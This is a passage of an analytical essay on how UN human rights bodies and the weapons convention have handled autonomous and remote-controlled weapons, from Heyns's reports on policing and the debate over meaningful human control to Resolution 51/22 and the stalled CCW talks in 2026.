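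Heyns thought states had a duty to supply less-lethal weapons, which save lives when an officer would otherwise use a gun. But he cited reports that police had injured or killed protesters and bystanders with rubber-coated metal bullets, electric-shock projectiles and tear gas. He also worried that an officer who is told a weapon is "less lethal" may stop asking whether the situation calls for any force of that kind.

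He listed several products to show that unmanned versions were coming. A South African company was making a riot-control drone called the Skunk, and an American firm was developing one that fires a dart charged with 80,000 volts. Another American drone could carry a shotgun or grenade launchers. Most of these were remote-controlled. The closest to an autonomous weapon was a German system that releases tear gas if an intruder ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area.

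The evidence for this list was thin. Heyns's footnotes cite the Russian broadcaster RT, technology magazines and, for the drone with the shotgun, the conspiracy website Prison Planet. These sources are better evidence of what companies were advertising than of what police forces were buying. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) still refers to the "expected use" of autonomous weapons in law enforcement.

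Remote-controlled weapons troubled Heyns even though a person makes every decision. He asked whether they should be as readily lawful in policing as they are in war, and gave reasons for doubt. A state has a duty to protect its own population, but not an enemy army, and officers who work from a distance may be unable to provide that protection. When he presented the report that October, he also asked who would be responsible for mistakes once officers were less personally involved, according to Common Dreams (2014), an American news site. He wrote that if police sent unmanned machines against striking miners, the miners could easily see this as less than human treatment, even if the weapons were unlikely to kill.

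The argument about responsibility is weaker for remote-controlled weapons than for autonomous ones, because a person fires the weapon and investigators can usually find out who it was, as Alston had noted in 2010. Remote control keeps the officer safe, but he cannot make an arrest and may see little of what is happening around his target.

A case in Dallas in July 2016 shows the difference between remote control and autonomy. After a shootout and failed negotiations, police sent a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to where the gunman was hiding and detonated them, killing him. Officers, not the robot, chose the target and the moment. *Killer Instinct Lethal Autonomous Weapons in the Modern Battle Landscape*, a note in the Texas Law Review, likens the robot to a remote-controlled car. It reports that the police chief publicly defended the decision, saying that they "saw no other option"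 and that the alternatives would have put officers in great danger.

Heyns cited the Dallas killing in his September 2016 report as proof that remote-controlled force had become a "stark reality" in policing, but he did not say whether the killing was lawful. The case is hard to decide by his own tests. He had written in 2014 that using a weapon like a bomb counts as intentional lethal force, so the killing had to be strictly unavoidable to protect life from a threat that was seconds away. The lives to be protected include the officers', but police who can send a robot instead of a colleague may also be able to wait, and it is unclear how immediate a threat the man posed while cornered.

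### The joint report on assemblies

In Resolution 25/38 of March 2014, the Council asked Kiai and Heyns for a joint report with practical recommendations on the proper management of assemblies, a request unrelated to robots. They sent out a questionnaire and held four consultations with governments and four more with over 90 experts from civil society, policing and other fields. Fifty-four states attended the last government consultation. A panel of nine advisers commented on drafts. The report went to the Council in March 2016 and covers topics ranging from how much notice organisers must give to whether police may film a march.

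Kiai and Heyns's 2016 report devotes a few lines to autonomous weapons. In paragraph 56, they note that more remote-controlled weapons are becoming available for policing assemblies, and urge great caution. Where police use advanced technology, officers must always remain "personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". Paragraph 67 lists ten recommendations on the use of force. In item (f), Kiai and Heyns write that "autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited", and that police should use remote-controlled force only with the greatest caution.

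The scope of item (f) is open to argument. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that had been pressing for a ban since 2013, presented it as a call for a general ban. Its *UN rapporteurs call for ban* said that the report included "a call to ban fully autonomous weapons" and invited all states to respond. The wording gives this reading some support, because item (e), just above, says that police should not use automatic firearms "in the policing of assemblies", while item (f) has no such limit.

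The context, however, suggests that item (f) was about policing. The Council had asked about assemblies, the section covers the use of force by police, and paragraph 56 cites Heyns's 2014 work on unmanned weapons in law enforcement. The second half of the item, on remote control, also makes most sense as advice to police. The Campaign left that half out and put a full stop after "prohibited". It also wrote that UN reports in 2014 had called for a moratorium, although Heyns's recommendations on autonomous weapons that year did not repeat the call. In his report to the Council, he asked only that it stay engaged with the issue.

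Kiai and Heyns more likely wanted to prohibit these weapons only in policing, though probably in all policing and not just at protests. They offered no argument about war, and a general ban would be out of place in a list that also covers tear gas training. Others used the report more narrowly. When the members of the weapons convention met in April 2016, the newsletter of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will quoted the rule on officers' personal control in connection with the right to peaceful assembly. The Campaign was nevertheless right about the direction in which Heyns's views were moving.

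In item (i), Kiai and Heyns asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene an expert group on less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems in law enforcement. Heyns had already made this request in his 2014 report to the General Assembly, where he also wanted the High Commissioner to propose a way to fill any gaps the experts found. In a September 2016 footnote, he still described both requests as recommendations and did not mention that a group had met.

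### From moratorium to ban

That September Heyns went beyond policing and supported a ban on all weapons "without meaningful human control". In 2013 he had called for a moratorium until there was a principle for deciding which autonomous weapons were acceptable. Diplomats and experts at the weapons convention had since developed the idea of meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, above all the release of force. Heyns explained that he had changed his position because he thought this idea supplied the principle. His objections to the weapons, which concerned targeting, accountability and dignity, were largely those he had raised in 2013.

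He also thought the real issue was what would happen over years, as machines learned and people gave up more and more decisions about life and death, whereas discussions tended to concern a single machine in a single attack. He expected giving up these decisions to be "probably irreversible". He offered no evidence for this forecast, but it explains why a pause no longer seemed enough to him.

The proposed ban was permanent, unlike the moratorium, but it covered fewer weapons. The moratorium would have applied to every lethal robot that picks its own targets, whereas the ban would have let states keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. In his 2017 article on armed conflict, Heyns rejected a blanket ban on autonomy because some autonomy might improve targeting and save civilians.

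Much therefore depends on what counts as meaningful control, but Heyns's definition is partly circular. He wrote in the 2017 article that people have meaningful control if they are the real decision-makers, to the extent that someone can be held accountable when things go wrong. But he also argued that nobody can be held accountable without control. A government that wanted to keep a weapon could name a responsible officer and declare that it had both control and accountability.

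Heyns required more personal involvement in decisions about force in policing than in war. He wrote in 2017 that in war a person must deliberate somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily over every release of force. In policing, he held that an officer must justify every shot separately, which is why he also objected to automatic fire. He gave the general reason in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (Heyns, 2016), an article that grew out of a talk to the weapons convention's members in May 2014. Police have a duty to protect the public, he argued, and their decisions about force need more personal involvement than a soldier's. He accepted that machines under meaningful control could extend what people can do, but he thought those people should then be held to a higher standard.

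Paragraph 56 of the joint report follows from this, and it is stricter than the prohibition in item (f). The officer who switched on the machine at the ministry gate could claim some control over it, since she knew the place, the warning and the rule about the line. That claim might be arguable under item (f), but it fails under paragraph 56 because by the afternoon no officer was controlling the release of each rubber bullet. The same claim would fail for any autonomous weapon, however good its sensors are.

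## Human rights bodies or the weapons convention: the dispute over the forum

Heyns wanted the Council to deal with autonomous weapons in war as well as in policing. Several governments thought the Council should leave the weapons to arms-control diplomats, and first said so on 30 May 2013, after he presented his report on LARs. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, transcribed the statements in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) and describes the debate as the first on these weapons in any multilateral body.

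### The debate of 30 May 2013

Speakers had up to three minutes each. Wareham counts "two dozen" states, but the transcript contains 19 national statements. Her list includes the European Union and the UN's disarmament office, and it names Pakistan twice because Pakistan also spoke for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

Few governments took a firm position on the weapons themselves. Pakistan went furthest, calling for a ban on their use. It argued that drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a technology once armies have it, and it cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium. Cuba apparently decided to do so at the last minute, since its written statement had not mentioned one. The OIC asked Heyns whether national moratoria would be enough. Only the United Kingdom openly opposed a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient.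 France took no position on a ban but said it had no weapons able to fire independently and did not intend to acquire any.

The United States pointed out that some weapons already met Heyns's definition. For decades it had operated the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences, which can work autonomously under human supervision. On that reading, a moratorium on use would have covered equipment already in service as well as future robots. Iran accused the United States of using LARs in Pakistan and Afghanistan, apparently mistaking drones for LARs. The American and British delegates both stressed that people control drones. Such confusion gave some weight to the American request for technical and military expertise in any further talks.

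The sharper disagreement was about where those talks should take place. The United Kingdom said the Council should not deal with the issue, because other bodies had more suitable mandates for new weapons governed by humanitarian law. The EU said the issue did not sit "squarely within the work of this council". The United States thought the issue went beyond the Council's core expertise, and wanted a forum that focused on humanitarian law and included the states that had such weapons or were considering them. France named the CCW as the forum and questioned the need for a panel under the High Commissioner for Human Rights. Even Austria, which found the idea of an expert panel interesting, did not think the Council was the right framework for it.

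Brazil wanted to use both forums. It supported the panel, and suggested that the CCW could discuss a future set of rules while the Council assessed the issue "from its own perspective". Switzerland and Sierra Leone also supported the panel, and the OIC looked forward to further debate in the Council. Wareham wrote that no state had questioned why the Council was discussing these weapons. Although nobody had objected to the subject, the British, American, French and EU delegates had all objected to discussing it in the Council.

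### What became of Heyns's recommendations

Sweden, which traditionally drafts the Council's resolution on unlawful killings, promised to present the next one in 2014. The resolution would renew the rapporteur's mandate and contain paragraphs "on the substance of the issue". Wareham took this to mean paragraphs on the report's recommendations, and the Campaign planned to lobby for them. But Sweden had spoken about extrajudicial executions in general and had not mentioned LARs.

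The weapons convention's members acted first. In November 2013 they told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. France thus got the forum it had asked for within six months. The experts met in May 2014, and again in 2015 and 2016.

Heyns returned to the Council on 12 June 2014. Only nine of the 32 speakers who responded to him mentioned autonomous weapons, according to *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014) by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which belonged to the Campaign. The drop from 2013 probably had more to do with his report than with governments' interest, since this time Heyns had devoted only a few paragraphs to the subject.

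Positions on the forum had hardly changed. Brazil, Pakistan and the OIC wanted the Council to stay involved, while Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to leave weapons to disarmament bodies such as the CCW. China and Russia expressed interest but did not take a side.

On 26 June the Council adopted Resolution 26/12, which renewed the rapporteur's mandate for three years. Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014) does not mention any paragraph in the resolution on autonomous weapons, a moratorium or an expert panel. The group found just one passage helpful, a general request that the rapporteur continue to examine situations "where early action might prevent further deterioration". It inferred only that the discussion "might continue" the next year.

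The Council never called for the moratoria, and the High Commissioner never convened the panel. The CCW's expert meetings did some of the work that Heyns had intended for the panel, since they brought together lawyers, roboticists and philosophers. But their discussions had to stay within the purposes of a convention on armed conflict.

### Expertise, humanitarian law and the "protection gap"

The case for the CCW rested partly on expertise. Delegations to a weapons convention are more likely to include people who can answer technical and military questions, such as whether a sensor can tell a soldier from a farmer. Heyns accepted in 2014 that the weapons were a disarmament issue too, but replied that each forum alone would lack the other's perspective.

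This is a good reply to anyone who wants the Council to stay out entirely, but not to someone who only wants the CCW to lead. The convention's members could also supply some of the missing perspective. Reaching Critical Will reported that Brazil, Croatia, Egypt, the Holy See, Mexico, Sierra Leone and South Africa noted the relevance of human rights law at the members' meeting in May 2014.

The sceptics also relied on the primacy of humanitarian law. If that law decides which killings in war are arbitrary, a human rights body may seem to have little to add. Heyns answered at a WILPF event during the June session that human rights law protects the dignity of everyone in a conflict, including combatants, whom humanitarian law allows an enemy to kill. This argument will persuade people who already share his objection to machines deciding whom to kill, but probably few others.

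His argument was stronger when he warned in 2014 that states might use autonomous weapons outside established conflicts, as they had used drones. A convention limited to armed conflict is poorly suited to dealing with killings outside it, especially when governments disagree about whether a conflict exists.

Policing is the clearest case for involving the Council, and Heyns foresaw a "protection gap" there if the Council stayed silent. The sceptics' two arguments do not apply to policing, because humanitarian law does not govern a police robot at a demonstration and military experts have no special knowledge of policing demonstrations. Switzerland, Egypt and Russia all raised uses outside combat in 2013, but the British, American, French and EU statements did not address them.

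Human rights law binds the police whatever weapon they use, so the gap would only be the lack of a place for states to discuss how that law applies. Other UN bodies were also working on police use of force. Heyns's September 2016 report to the General Assembly mentions a handbook on the subject that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime was writing with the High Commissioner's office. But a handbook for police cannot replace a debate among governments about whether police should have autonomous weapons at all.

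The argument also supports a smaller role than the one Heyns wanted, since it justifies the Council discussing police robots but not missiles. Heyns wrote in 2016 that the Council's mandate to address the right to life in armed conflict was "now well established", although three governments had told it two years earlier to leave weapons to other bodies. His practical advice was more modest, as he urged the Council to follow the CCW's next decision closely and to keep the possible use of autonomous weapons in law enforcement on its own agenda.

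### Deadlock in one forum, a warning from another

That decision came in December 2016, when the CCW's Fifth Review Conference established a Group of Governmental Experts open to all members (CCW High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). The group began meeting in 2017 and in 2019 agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

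States in the CCW could not agree on whether to negotiate new law. At the Review Conference in December 2021, many wanted to start work on a treaty. The CCW decides by consensus, so opposition from states including the United States, Russia and India blocked the proposal, and the conference agreed only to more talks. In 2013 the sceptics could reasonably argue that the Council should leave the issue to the CCW. That argument was weaker after eight years of discussion without a negotiation, although the deadlock did not give the Council any more expertise.

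Meanwhile the Human Rights Committee, a separate body from the Council, had taken a position. Its 18 independent experts monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2014 Heyns had suggested that the committee write a new general comment, or interpretation, on the right to life, as the existing one dated from 1982. He was a member of the committee when it adopted the new comment, General Comment 36, in October 2018.

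The comment advises states not to develop or deploy autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to comply with the right to life and other international law. Like Heyns in 2013, it places the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. Unlike his proposed moratorium, it also covers development. The comment is not binding, but it interprets a treaty that the United States, Russia, India and the United Kingdom have joined.

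Less happened in the Council. Callamard reported to it in 2020 on targeted killings by armed drones, and its Advisory Committee reported in 2021 on new digital technologies in general. Neither report focused on autonomous weapons.

### Resolution 51/22

In September 2022 Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay, none of which was then a member of the Council, submitted a draft resolution, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022). The draft requested a study from the Advisory Committee, due by the Council's sixtieth session in autumn 2025. Panama and Austria led the negotiations and held four rounds of informal consultations. On 7 October the Council adopted a revised text without a vote, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 42nd meeting* (2022).

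Introducing the draft, Austria argued that algorithms cannot make ethical choices or understand the value of human life. It acknowledged the discussions in other forums but said they had a different focus. Russia replied that the whole subject lay outside the Council's remit and belonged in disarmament bodies. It had proposed three amendments but withdrew them after the sponsors changed three paragraphs of the preamble. Russia, an observer without a vote, distanced itself from the consensus.

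The changes weakened the text on human control. The September draft stressed "the importance of human decision-making over the use of force". The adopted version, printed in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Human Rights Council* (2022), refers only to "the imperative of a human remaining central in the use of force". Mexico regretted that the sponsors had given up the phrase "meaningful human control", which was already missing from the September draft. The sponsors also removed a warning about "certain forms of automated decision-making". ECNL's *UN HRC 51* (2022), a summary by a civil-society law centre, still quoted that warning as part of the resolution six days after the Council adopted it without a vote.

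The sponsors also changed the reference to the humanitarian-law talks. Their draft required the Advisory Committee to take account of discussions "in the field of international humanitarian law" and about the applicable legal framework. The final text refers, in both places, to "ongoing discussions within the United Nations system". This covers the CCW talks without naming them or treating humanitarian law as the only relevant law. The resolution also describes human rights law and humanitarian law as "complementary and mutually reinforcing", which is close to the position Alston and Heyns had needed to comment on war at all. The United States complained that the text did not adequately reflect the primacy of humanitarian law.

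The resolution does not mention autonomous weapons by name or cite Alston's or Heyns's reports. It only asks the Advisory Committee to consider relevant work by the Council's "special procedures", which include the rapporteurs. Paraguay made the connection in the debate. Its delegate recalled that the rapporteur had urged the Council in 2014 to deal with autonomous weapons, and cited General Comment 36.

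The words "military domain" in the resolution's title fit oddly with the protection-gap argument. Heyns's strongest reason for involving the Council was policing, where the CCW has no role, but the sponsors chose military use, where the two forums overlap most. The United Kingdom objected that unclear wording seemed to extend the resolution to peacetime as well as armed conflict, though that ambiguity was useful to anyone worried about the gap.

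Some states that had been sceptical in 2013 had changed their positions. Austria, which had doubted that the Council was the right framework for an expert panel, now led a resolution that asked for an expert study. France now saw value in a discussion in the Council, provided that it did not encroach on specialised forums. It said it would abstain, but no vote took place.

The United Kingdom now objected to systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but it still thought that the resolution fell outside the Council's mandate. The United States warned against duplicating or undermining the CCW's work. It said that it knew of no evidence for the resolution's concerns about rights violations and bias, and that precision-guided weapons had reduced the risk to civilians. Poland feared that the resolution might undermine the CCW expert group's legitimacy.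 All three nevertheless joined the consensus. They gave up little by doing so, because a study is not binding and they could use their statements to tell the Advisory Committee what to take into account.

Russia had moved the other way. In 2013 it had asked Heyns about uses outside combat and promised to follow his work with interest. India had spoken in the 2013 debate without addressing LARs. *General Comments by India* (2022), from its Permanent Mission, now called the subject "extraneous to the mandate of the Human Rights Council". India wanted the Council to avoid duplicating the CCW. Pakistan's answer resembled Brazil's in 2013. It said that bodies that work by consensus should continue to handle the security questions, while the Council considered the effects on human rights.

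India repeated its objections to the Advisory Committee in 2024, arguing that humanitarian law "and not the law of human rights" applies in the military domain (Permanent Mission of India, *Statement by India at the 31st session*, 2024). This position is hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's view that the right to life still applies in war. The CCW, where India wanted the discussion to stay, remained deadlocked. Midway through its Review Conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the talks will continue until 2028, according to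 Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.
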